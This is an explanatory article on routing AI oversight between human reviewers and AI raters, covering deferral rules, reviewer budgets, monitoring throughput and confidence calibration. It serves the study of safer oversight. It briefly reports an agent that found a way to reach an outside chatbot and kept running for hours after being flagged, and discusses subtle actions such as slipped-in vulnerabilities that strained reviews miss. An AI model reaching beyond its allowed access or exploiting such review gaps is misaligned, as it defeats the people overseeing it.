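# Dividing AI oversight between people and models: giving hard cases to people and routine cases to AI

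## What does it mean to divide oversight between people and models?

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces or does, and acting on the result. It happens during training, testing and customer use. For a system already in use, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the same two tasks, which are watching for failures, unsafe behaviour or biased outcomes, and intervening, for instance by overriding a decision or changing an input. Either a person or another model can do the checking. Developers increasingly give it to models because people cannot read everything and cannot always judge what they do read.

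Suppose a company has 100,000 answers from its chatbot to check, and its reviewers have time for 5,000. They could read 5,000 at random and leave the rest unchecked. Or the company could have an AI rater, a model that judges another model's outputs, grade all of them. The AI rater is cheap enough to run on every answer, but it makes mistakes, so the company might keep its verdict on most answers and pass the rest to the reviewers. Routing (several papers call it hybridisation) means choosing, case by case, whose judgement to use. The router is the rule or model that makes the choice, and deferral means passing a case from the model to a person. A simple router uses the AI rater's confidence, a number that should express how likely its verdict is to be correct. The router sorts the 100,000 answers by confidence and sends the lowest 5,000 to people.

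One answer in twenty is a large share for people to review by current standards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that the largest developers have disclosed about their own agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read between one in a million and one in two million of the total. Automated systems filter the flagged transcripts and AI summarizes them before people read those 50, so models do most of the routing as well as most of the reading.

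### For whom is a case hard?

Giving hard cases to people and routine ones to AI requires deciding what "hard" means. It can mean that the model is likely to be wrong, that a person finds the case difficult, or that much is at stake, and these definitions pick out different cases.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, mentions an AI system that missed a joke and recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. An AI rater that misses the same joke will approve the answer. Almost any human reviewer would catch the mistake in seconds, and few people are likely to follow the advice.

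Their document also describes an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Part of that job is checking that every cross-reference leads to a clause that exists. People are slow at this and their attention slips. A model with a short script will very probably get it right, and a wrong clause number in a draft is easy to fix.

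An agent might send a one-line request for permission to delete a customer database. A person and a model can both understand the request and will probably both judge it correctly, but a wrong approval could permanently destroy the data. Companies do divide some work according to how much damage a mistake could cause. According to Pistillo and colleagues, consequential go/no-go decisions at the big developers, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model, still rest with people such as chief executives and safety committees. The possible damage is a good reason to want a person answerable for the decision, but it doesn't make that person a better judge than a model.

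If accuracy is the only goal, a case should go to a person when the person is more likely than the model to judge it correctly. A case that both find hard may not be worth a reviewer's time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI rater check the facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them and the people, by majority vote, on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, both did worse, but the AI rater's accuracy fell further, to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the people.

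Suppose the company's reviewers and AI rater were exactly as accurate as those in that experiment. If the reviewers replaced the AI rater's verdicts on 5,000 randomly chosen answers, they would make about 355 more mistakes than the AI rater would have. On 5,000 answers like those 280 sentences, they would make about 540 fewer. These estimates are rough and somewhat favor routing, because each human verdict pooled 5.5 ratings on average, and Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same data they scored. Still, the same amount of human work can make the result worse or better depending on which answers people review.

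### Four places to divide the work

Developers can split oversight in at least four places, and a mistake does different damage in each.

One is the labelling of training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to shape a chatbot's behaviour, raters compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model on these labels to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. A wrong label therefore spreads, because the reward model applies what it learned from the label to outputs that nobody looked at. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the supervision available for this as a fixed budget of money for human raters, computing power for automatic ones, and the quality of feedback each can give.

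Developers also use similar judgements in evaluation, to test a model by estimating a rate, such as the share of its answers that contain a false claim. Grading errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but errors mostly in one direction do not. If people review only the cases where the AI rater has low confidence, all of its confident mistakes remain in the score.

Monitoring concerns systems that are already running, so speed matters. Pistillo and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

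The last place where oversight can be divided is the approval of an agent's actions before they happen. Google DeepMind (2025) advises that a monitor that is unsure whether an action is safe should either reject it or flag it for further review. Rejection requires neither the model's best guess nor a reviewer's time, but it may prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate task. Flagging may leave the agent waiting for an answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that around 80% of Claude session time is already spent idle, waiting for human input, which gives whoever runs such agents a strong motive to defer less.

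### Routing and assistance

Routing assigns each case to either a person or a model to judge. With assistance, both work on the same case, and the person judges it after seeing some of the model's work, such as a critique, a set of sources or a proposed verdict. Jain and colleagues distinguish assistance from hybridisation by whether the raters work in isolation. Under hybridisation, people and AI raters each work alone and a rule combines their judgements afterwards, whereas an assisted rater has the AI's help while judging. Assistance is appealing in a case like the long contract because a second model looks for flaws and points to a few lines, and the lawyer only has to decide whether those lines are flawed.

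Assistance alone would not be enough for the company with 100,000 answers. A person would still have to review every answer, and the reviewers would have to work twenty times faster than they do now. Assistance can also lead reviewers to accept the model's judgement when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. This cannot happen to a reviewer who has never seen the AI rater's verdict.

That protection holds only if the reviewer judges the case without a model's help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that knowledge workers increasingly outsource their work to chatbots. A reviewer who does this sends the deferred case back to a model, so the company pays for a human judgement it doesn't get.

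Real systems often mix the two arrangements. Anthropic's reviewers get transcripts that automated filters have selected and models have summarised, so their work is both routed and assisted. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human-review steps. It is unclear how many problems those steps miss.

### Two problems called scalable oversight

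Researchers discuss much of this under the heading of scalable oversight. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes two problems that the term covers: it is expensive to have people evaluate a system's behaviour frequently, and some behaviour is so complex that it is difficult to evaluate.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote mainly about the shortage of human evaluation. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores well on that signal, but a user who inspected the office closely would be unhappy. An AI rater is also a proxy for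 the user's judgment, though a far better one than visible dirt.

Amodei and colleagues mainly proposed letting the learning system see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, and having it learn as much as possible from those. The attempts could be chosen at random, and they suggested a first experiment with 10%. Alternatively, the system could request the reward wherever it would be most useful. They found this version, a form of active learning, more interesting. It resembles routing, but the aims differ slightly, because an active learner picks the cases that will teach it most, while a router picks the cases that a person will judge better than a model.

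A small formula in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic analysis, shows how the shortage gets worse as models produce more. Let *m* be the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, *V* the human capacity available, *G* the number of outputs and *κ* the human capacity that one output uses up. While people cannot keep up, the share of outputs that someone or something checks is

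*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*).

If machines can check a fifth of the outputs and people have time to check half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs doubles, that share drops to 40%. For the company with 5,000 slots and no mechanical checking, the same doubling reduces the share from 5% to 2.5%.

Sometimes *m* is close to one. When OpenAI produced a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, around 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them. Nobody has to read them all to trust the result, because a computer checked the proof. Most work has no such checker. Using an AI rater is an attempt to raise *m* without one, and how well it works depends on how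 often the rater's verdicts are right.

Google DeepMind's safety team uses a separate name, "amplified oversight", for the problem of supervising difficult cases. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe the aim as supervising any single situation nearly as well as a human who completely understood why the AI system produced its output, even if the system has superhuman abilities. They avoid the usual term because their aim, unlike that of monitoring, need not include scaling to large numbers of situations. Shah and Farquhar (2026) keep the same emphasis in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, where they describe the goal as letting weak overseers give good incentives to strong systems during training.

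Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this emphasis misses the more central use of such techniques. His essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* considers an AI that takes a great many actions. A person could eventually understand any one of them, but a developer overseeing them all has to limit the human labour on each to a small fraction of the whole project's budget. Actions too subtle for, say, a twenty-minute review will get through long before anyone meets an action that no amount of study could explain. The discussion under the essay gives the example of an agent that submits a change to a code base. To judge whether the change is good or slips in a vulnerability, the reviewer has to understand the relevant code, the agent's new tests and the purpose of the change, and may need to read through everything the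 agent did along the way.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction between actions that are too expensive to check and actions that people could never check disappears when the actions are arbitrarily subtle. His case depends on a guess that much of the risk will come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these models would escape a review that used the project's entire budget. Someone who expects models to pull far ahead of people quickly has less reason to agree. However, the difficulty with the long contract that Google DeepMind uses to illustrate amplified oversight is also cost, since expert lawyers could check it but would take far too long.

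He also distinguishes two ways oversight can be inadequate. Throughput can be too low, so the budget doesn't cover enough judgements, or latency can be too high, so the judgements arrive late. A surge of alarms causes both. At 50 transcripts a week, clearing a backlog of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks.

The volume of AI output already seems to be straining human review in software development. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts can't understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Fewer comments could partly mean cleaner code, so this is weaker evidence than a count of missed bugs. But it fits what people inside AI companies report. Bodkin and colleagues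 quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Routing addresses the problem of too many cases by using human time where a person is likely to do better than the AI rater. It helps with hard cases only when they are hard for just one of the two, so that the cross-references can go to the model and the pizza joke to the reviewer. When neither can tell a good output from a bad one, the router is choosing between two unreliable verdicts. The case then has to be made easier to judge, which debate, amplification and similar methods try to do.

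## When should a case go to a person?

For any case *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the AI rater judges it correctly and *h*(*x*) the chance that a person does. An AI judgement costs *c*ₘ, a human one costs *c*ₕ, and a wrong judgement costs *L*, all in the same currency. Leaving the case with the AI rater then costs, on average,

*c*ₘ + *L* × (1 − *m*(*x*)),

and giving it to a person costs

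*c*ₕ + *L* × (1 − *h*(*x*)).

The person is the cheaper choice when

*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / *L*.

The left side is the person's advantage in accuracy on this case. The right side is the threshold that this advantage must exceed, which is the extra price of a human judgement divided by the cost of a mistake. In many systems the router uses the AI rater's confidence, so the AI rater has already judged the case when the router acts. The company has then spent *c*ₘ either way, and the threshold is *c*ₕ / *L*.

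Suppose the company with 100,000 answers pays $3 more for a human review than for an AI review. The table applies the rule to four cases with invented numbers.

| Case | *m*(*x*) | *h*(*x*) | *L* | Person's advantage | Bar | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that the chatbot took literally | 0.55 | 0.97 | $20 | 0.42 | 0.15 | person |
| Cross-references in a contract | 0.99 | 0.90 | $20 | −0.09 | 0.15 | model |
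| A claim about an obscure medieval charter | 0.55 | 0.58 | $20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | model |
| A request to delete a database | 0.97 | 0.98 | $10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | person |

The joke and the charter are equally hard for the AI rater, so a router that used only the AI rater's confidence would treat them alike. But having a person review either one costs $3, and the review avoids $8.40 of expected damage for the joke and only $0.60 for the charter. If a mistake about the charter cost more than $100, the rule would send it to a person, who would still be wrong 42% of the time.

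In the database case, the person is only one percentage point more accurate than the model, but that point is worth $100 when a mistake costs $10,000. As the stakes rise, the accuracy advantage a person needs shrinks towards zero, but the person must still be more accurate than the model. If the person were right only 96% of the time, the request would stay with the model however valuable the data.

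### From the reject option to learning to defer

Many routers use *m*(*x*) alone. That is correct if people are equally accurate on every case and every mistake costs the same, because *h* is then a constant and the rule becomes

*m*(*x*) < *h* − (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / *L*.

If people are right 90% of the time and the bar is 0.15, the company should send a case to a person whenever the AI rater has less than a 75% chance of being right.

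C. K. Chow found a cut-off of this kind for pattern-recognition systems decades before AI raters existed. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes the version from Chow's 1970 paper. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining to answer carries a fixed penalty ε. The best policy is to decline whenever the chance of error is above ε. Chow's theory doesn't include a reviewer, so in the example just given, the reviewer's time (0.15) and the reviewer's own mistakes (0.10) are both counted in ε, which is 0.25.

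It can be hard to weigh declined cases against errors, for instance when an error can kill someone and a declined case takes up hours. A designer can instead cap the error rate among accepted answers or the share of cases the system declines. Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution, which is to rank cases by their chance of error and decline those above a cut-off, with a random draw if several cases tie there. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already solved the version that caps the share of declined cases, in 1957.

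So if *h* is constant, a confidence score only has to rank the cases correctly. If an AI rater is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the company can move the cut-off. But a single cut-off can't correct for a score that is too high on medical questions and too low on legal ones, because that score ranks the cases wrongly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate cut-offs for different classes.

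Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put the reviewer into the theory. They start from a standard way of training a model with a reject option. Let *s* be 1 when the model passes on a case and 0 when it answers. Training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × γ,

where γ is a fixed penalty for passing. Their method, learning to defer, replaces γ with the loss of the person who receives that case:

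(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss).

They proved that the two objectives can be made equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never makes a mistake. Otherwise the objectives can lead to different decisions. In their example, a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind, so a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

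Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for a system that counts mistakes. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The system's loss is the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [model wrong] + *r*(*x*) × ([person wrong] + *c*(*x*)),

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and *c*(*x*) is an optional charge for asking the person. Without the charge, the loss is lowest when the system defers exactly where *h*(*x*) is at least *m*(*x*). With it, the person's advantage has to cover *c*(*x*). Setting *c*(*x*) to (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / *L* gives the rule at the start of this section.

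Minimising this loss directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more possible answer. A classifier with two answers gets three outputs, which add up to 1. On each training case its loss is

−log(output for the correct answer) − [person right] × log(output for deferring).

The model is trained with the ordinary loss when the person is wrong, but when the person is right it can also lower its loss by moving towards deferral. At the minimum loss, each answer's output is proportional to its chance of being correct, and the deferral output is proportional, on the same scale, to the person's chance of being right. For example, if two possible answers have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of being correct and the person has a 0.9 chance of being right, dividing by the total of 1.9 gives outputs of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. The deferral output is the largest, so the system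 defers. Training needs examples with a correct answer and a record of the person's answer, but no separate estimate of *h*(*x*).

Training the model and the router together can also produce a more useful model. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a model that can only separate the answers with a straight line. The person is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained on both groups, it probably fits neither. If the person handles the larger group, the model can fit the smaller one well. A company that buys its AI rater from someone else usually can't train the model and router together. It has to estimate *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) for the model it has and compare them, which still gives the right routing for that model if the estimates are good.

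*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have since extended the loss to several experts. By the same principle, if a lawyer, a chemist and an AI rater are all available, the case goes to whichever has the lowest sum of fee and expected damage from mistakes.

### Spending a fixed number of reviews

The company has already paid for 5,000 reviews, so it has to decide where to use them. If all mistakes are equally serious, sending case *x* to a person avoids *h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) mistakes on average. The company should rank the 100,000 answers by that difference and send the top 5,000, stopping early if the difference falls to zero. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that a cut-off on this difference is optimal for any given model and any cap on the share of cases people can take.

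The difference at the cut-off also shows whether the budget is too small. If the 5,000th answer has a difference of 0.2 and a mistake costs $20, one more review would prevent about $4 of damage. If a review costs $3, the company should pay for more of them.

When stakes vary, the company should rank cases by *L* × (*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)). The deletion request then comes first at $100, followed by the joke at $8.40 and the charter at 60 cents. If some reviews take much longer than others, dividing each case's value by the minutes its review takes gives a good approximate ranking.

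Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried a version of this on photographs of the retina used to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. They ranked the images by estimated human error minus estimated algorithmic error and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was greatest. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Although the algorithm was better on average, dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, and a range of divisions beat either working alone.

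Some of that gain came from having more doctors look at each remaining image. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so doctors could spend that time on the others. Raghu and colleagues therefore write human error as a function of both the case and the effort put into it. The company could also use its 5,000 reviews to have two people check each of 2,500 answers, if a second opinion on a difficult answer prevents more mistakes than a single opinion on an easier one.

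### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for working out the most that routing could gain. Opportunity is the share of cases on which the person is right and the model is wrong, and risk is the share on which the reverse is true. An oracle router is a hypothetical router that picks a correct judgement whenever either the person or the model has one.

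Here is an invented set of 1,000 cases that both sides have judged:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 620 | 120 |
| **Person wrong** | 180 | 80 |

Of the 1,000 cases, the model is right on 800 (80%) and the person on 740 (74%). Only the person is right on 12% of cases, which is the opportunity, and only the model is right on 18%, which is the risk. The oracle router fails only on the 80 cases that both get wrong, so its accuracy is 92%.

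The oracle's accuracy always equals the model's accuracy plus opportunity. It also equals the person's accuracy plus risk. Here that is 80 + 12 or 74 + 18. The more accurate side must therefore be the one with the smaller amount added, and the oracle's gain over the better side is

min(opportunity, risk).

In this table, that is 12 points. If opportunity is zero, people cannot correct any of the model's mistakes. If risk is zero, the model is never right where people are wrong, so letting people judge everything is already as accurate as the oracle. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% for one pairing of people and a model on safety-related tasks.

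A real router will usually fall short of the oracle even with perfect estimates of *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*), because some of the oracle's gains come from lucky guesses. If the reviewer tosses a coin on every yes-or-no question and the model is right 80% of the time, the coin will be right on half of the model's mistakes, so opportunity is 10% and the oracle reaches 90%. But no router can tell in advance which tosses will be right. If the model is never worse than chance on any case, the best policy is to always use the model's answer, and accuracy stays at 80%. In general, the highest accuracy a router can achieve is the average, over all cases, of the larger of *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*).

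The gain that a given router actually makes over the model alone follows from a simple identity. Nothing changes on cases the model keeps, so

gain = share routed × (human accuracy − model accuracy on that share),

with both accuracies measured on the routed cases. Suppose a router sends people 200 of the 1,000 cases. On those 200 people are right 150 times and the model 110 times, or 75% against 55%. The gain is 0.2 × 20, or 4 percentage points, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Routing 200 cases at random would, on average, change it by 0.2 × (74 − 80), a loss of 1.2 points.

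The 4-point gain is also the share of cases people corrected minus the share they made wrong. Of the 200 routed cases, for example, people might have fixed the model's mistake in 70 and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 30. To come closer to the oracle's 12 points, the router has to send people more of the 120 cases they would correct without also sending many of the 180 they would get wrong after the model got them right.

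### What the theory takes for granted

All of this treats a person's ability on a case, *h*(*x*), as fixed, but it may depend on the routing itself. A company that measures its reviewers on an ordinary mixture of answers and then sends them only strange ones may find that they tire sooner or have less to compare each answer with. It may also measure the accuracy of a group and then rely on one person. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 78% of the time. A router that uses 78% as *h*(*x*) but sends the case to only one of them will defer too often. In a related result for numerical judgements, Okati and colleagues prove that replacing the spread of human answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the system's loss.

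Using a single *L* assumes that all kinds of mistake do the same damage. Two judges of an agent's requests could both be right 95% of the time, with one wrongly approving deletions and the other wrongly refusing harmless edits. Replacing *L* × (1 − *m*(*x*)) with the expected damage from the mistakes the model actually makes fixes the formula, but someone has to estimate that damage, which is very hard for a wrong training label.

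The cost rule also assumes that a reviewer is always free. Capping the share of cases sent to people deals with a shortage of reviewers over a month, but if a monitor raises most of its alarms in one night, the rule must also account for the consequences of waiting. If no reviewer is free at 3 a.m., the better choice may be to block the action.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

The rule requires knowing how accurate the person and the model each are on the case at hand. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed formula based on the two sides' confidence is safe in general, even if both are calibrated, meaning that each is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

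The theorem by Peng and colleagues concerns yes-or-no questions. Two or more judges each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed formula turns those probabilities into a verdict. Peng and colleagues set a low standard for calling the formula reliable, which is that it must be at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible setting. They call it non-collaborative if it always follows the same judge, except possibly when another judge is completely certain. (If the judge it follows gives exactly 50%, the formula must always return the same verdict, which can be either yes or no.) The theorem states that every reliable formula is non-collaborative. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge are therefore all unreliable in this sense.

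An invented example shows how this can happen. The AI rater and a reviewer both estimate the probability that each of 200 answers is harmful.

| Answers | AI rater's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

The AI rater and the reviewer are both calibrated. Of the 100 answers to which the AI rater gives a 0.9 probability of being harmful, 90 are harmful, and of the 100 to which it gives 0.4, 40 are. The same is true for the reviewer. Working alone, each is right on 150 of the 200 answers, or 75%.

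If the company keeps the AI rater's verdict where its estimate is 0.9 and sends the reviewer the answers where it is 0.4, meaning the AI rater is only 60% confident that they are harmless, the combined system judges only 140 answers correctly, or 70%. On the half sent to the reviewer, the reviewer is right 50% of the time, while the AI rater would have been right 60% of the time. With records of both sides' past judgements and the correct verdicts, the company would instead send the reviewer the answers on which the AI rater is confident and keep the AI rater's verdict on the rest. The combined system would then judge 160 answers correctly.

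The example is contrived, and real errors may never line up like this, but it shows that calibration doesn't measure how one side's accuracy depends on the other's judgement. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can make up for this. One is independence between the judges' errors, which nobody can guarantee for people and models. The other is learning from data how the judgements and the outcomes are related. Learning to defer uses the second, and a company can approximate it by having people judge a sample of answers at every level of the AI rater's confidence.

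The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one side decides by default and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Strictly, though, the guarantee requires a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1, so even 95% confidence isn't enough.

Even with data on both the person and the model, a router can't use facts that only the person knows. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that a router is optimal only if its information separates the cases where the person has the advantage from the rest. If the reviewer uses facts that the router can't observe, the router has to average over them. Suppose a reviewer checks messages full of local slang and knows the slang in half of them. The reviewer is right 98% of the time on those and 60% on the others, which averages to 79%. If the model is right 85% of the time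 on both kinds, the router keeps every message with the model. A router that could identify the messages whose slang the reviewer knows would send only those to the reviewer, raising overall accuracy to 91.5%.

The more fine-grained a person's expertise is, the more detailed the router must be to track it. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router this good may learn so much of what the person knows that the person is no longer needed. They find that the person's hidden knowledge is much less of a problem when a system combines the person's judgement with the model's, because the person's answer then reflects some of that knowledge.

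In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested such a combination. They asked 171 neuroscience experts to tell real study abstracts from versions with altered results, and gave the same 100 pairs to three Llama 2 models. A logistic regression combined the judgements, weighting each by its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a human judgement improved every combination of models. Llama 2 is very old, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that weren't too far ahead of people, so the result may not hold for current models.

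Combining verdicts also requires a person to judge every case, which the company with 100,000 answers can't afford. But it could combine verdicts on the 5,000 answers it sends to people at no extra cost, because the AI rater has already judged them.

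## Can a model's mistakes be predicted well enough to route by?

The company can use its 5,000 reviews well only if it can tell, before anyone reads the answers, which of the AI rater's verdicts are likely to be wrong. The routing rule depends on *m*(*x*), the chance that the AI rater is right on a given case. The company can't observe this chance directly, so it has to estimate it from a confidence score.

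### Where a confidence score comes from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the AI rater to give, along with its verdict, a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be right. This stated confidence costs almost nothing and works with any model a company can rent. But the number is generated text and need not track the model's accuracy. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), for example, a small model that interprets images stated almost the same confidence on every clear picture.

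The company can also ask the AI rater the same question several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the verdict may change between attempts. If four of five sampled verdicts are "harmful", the agreement score is 80%. Sampling five verdicts costs five times as much as sampling one, and the score doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

Counting matching answers is harder when they are free text. Suppose the AI rater has to name the faulty clause in a contract. Three of its five replies point to clause 12 in different words, one points to clause 40 and one to clause 7. A method called semantic entropy first groups replies that mean the same thing and then measures how spread out the groups are:

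*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies in each group. *H* is zero if all the replies agree and largest if all five differ. Dividing *H* by that largest value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score, which is 0.41 here. If both dissenting replies had named clause 40, the score would be 0.58, although clause 12 gets three votes out of five either way. For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy ranks cases exactly as simple agreement does.

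A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal state rather than its words. The internal state is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers train the probe on states recorded for answers they have already marked right or wrong. Shi and colleagues used the state at the last token of the answer, from a layer halfway through the model. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a frontier model usually don't have.

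Shi and colleagues also trained a confidence estimator for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The estimator is the same model with some added weights. It reads the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, then predicts whether the answer is correct.

All these methods require the AI rater to judge the case first. A router that reads only the question avoids running the AI rater on cases that go to a person. Shi and colleagues tried two such routers. One was a probe on Qwen's internal state just after it had read the question, trained on records of whether the person or the model had been right. The other was a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with written instructions about which cases suit people (conversations involving emotional manipulation, for instance) and which suit AI (finding a detail in a long document). GPT-5.4-mini's choices were unstable. Adding eight worked examples to the instructions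 changed where it sent 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose AI.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI rater is right on 700 of 1,000 answers and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its "70%" verdicts are right, but its confidence scores are useless for routing. Any cut-off either keeps all 1,000 verdicts or sends them all to people, and if reviewers have time for only 100, using the scores to choose them is no better than picking at random. The scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar example to explain why researchers need to measure both calibration and discrimination.

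Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group verdicts by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For discrimination they often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

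The table compares three invented AI raters that are each right on 700 of 1,000 answers. Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 600 answers (540 right), 40% on 400 (160 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 600, 80% on the same 400 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

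The rater in the bottom row is badly overconfident, but it is as useful for routing as the one above it. With either rater, the company can send reviewers the 400 verdicts with the lower confidence score, which contain 240 of the 300 mistakes. A company that chose by calibration error or Brier score would rank the bottom rater behind the one that always states 70%.

Real scores with similar calibration can also differ in how well they separate right from wrong answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement among samples and 0.037 for a score from the model's internals. These differences could be due to chance, and the three scores covered partly different questions. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that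 accuracy varied much more between its high and low scores. In the experiment with the small vision model, calibration charts for clear images looked the same for stated and internal confidence, but AUROC on those predictions was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite problem in several open models, whose scores separated right from wrong answers well but were poorly calibrated.

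### What rescaling can repair

Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. If the company checks a sample of the overconfident rater's verdicts, it will find that "99%" means about 90% and "80%" means about 40%, and it can replace the numbers. Platt scaling does this with a smooth S-shaped curve. It turns a raw score *s* into

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*as* + *b*))),

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit the checked sample. Isotonic regression fits a staircase instead. It sorts the sample by score, and wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring cases and gives them their average accuracy, until the steps never go down. The staircase can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more data than a curve with only two adjustable numbers.

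Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so it doesn't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested both methods on 191 questions answered by GPT-5-mini. The raw score had an AUROC of 0.804, which stayed the same with Platt scaling and rose to 0.809 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression also reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.034.

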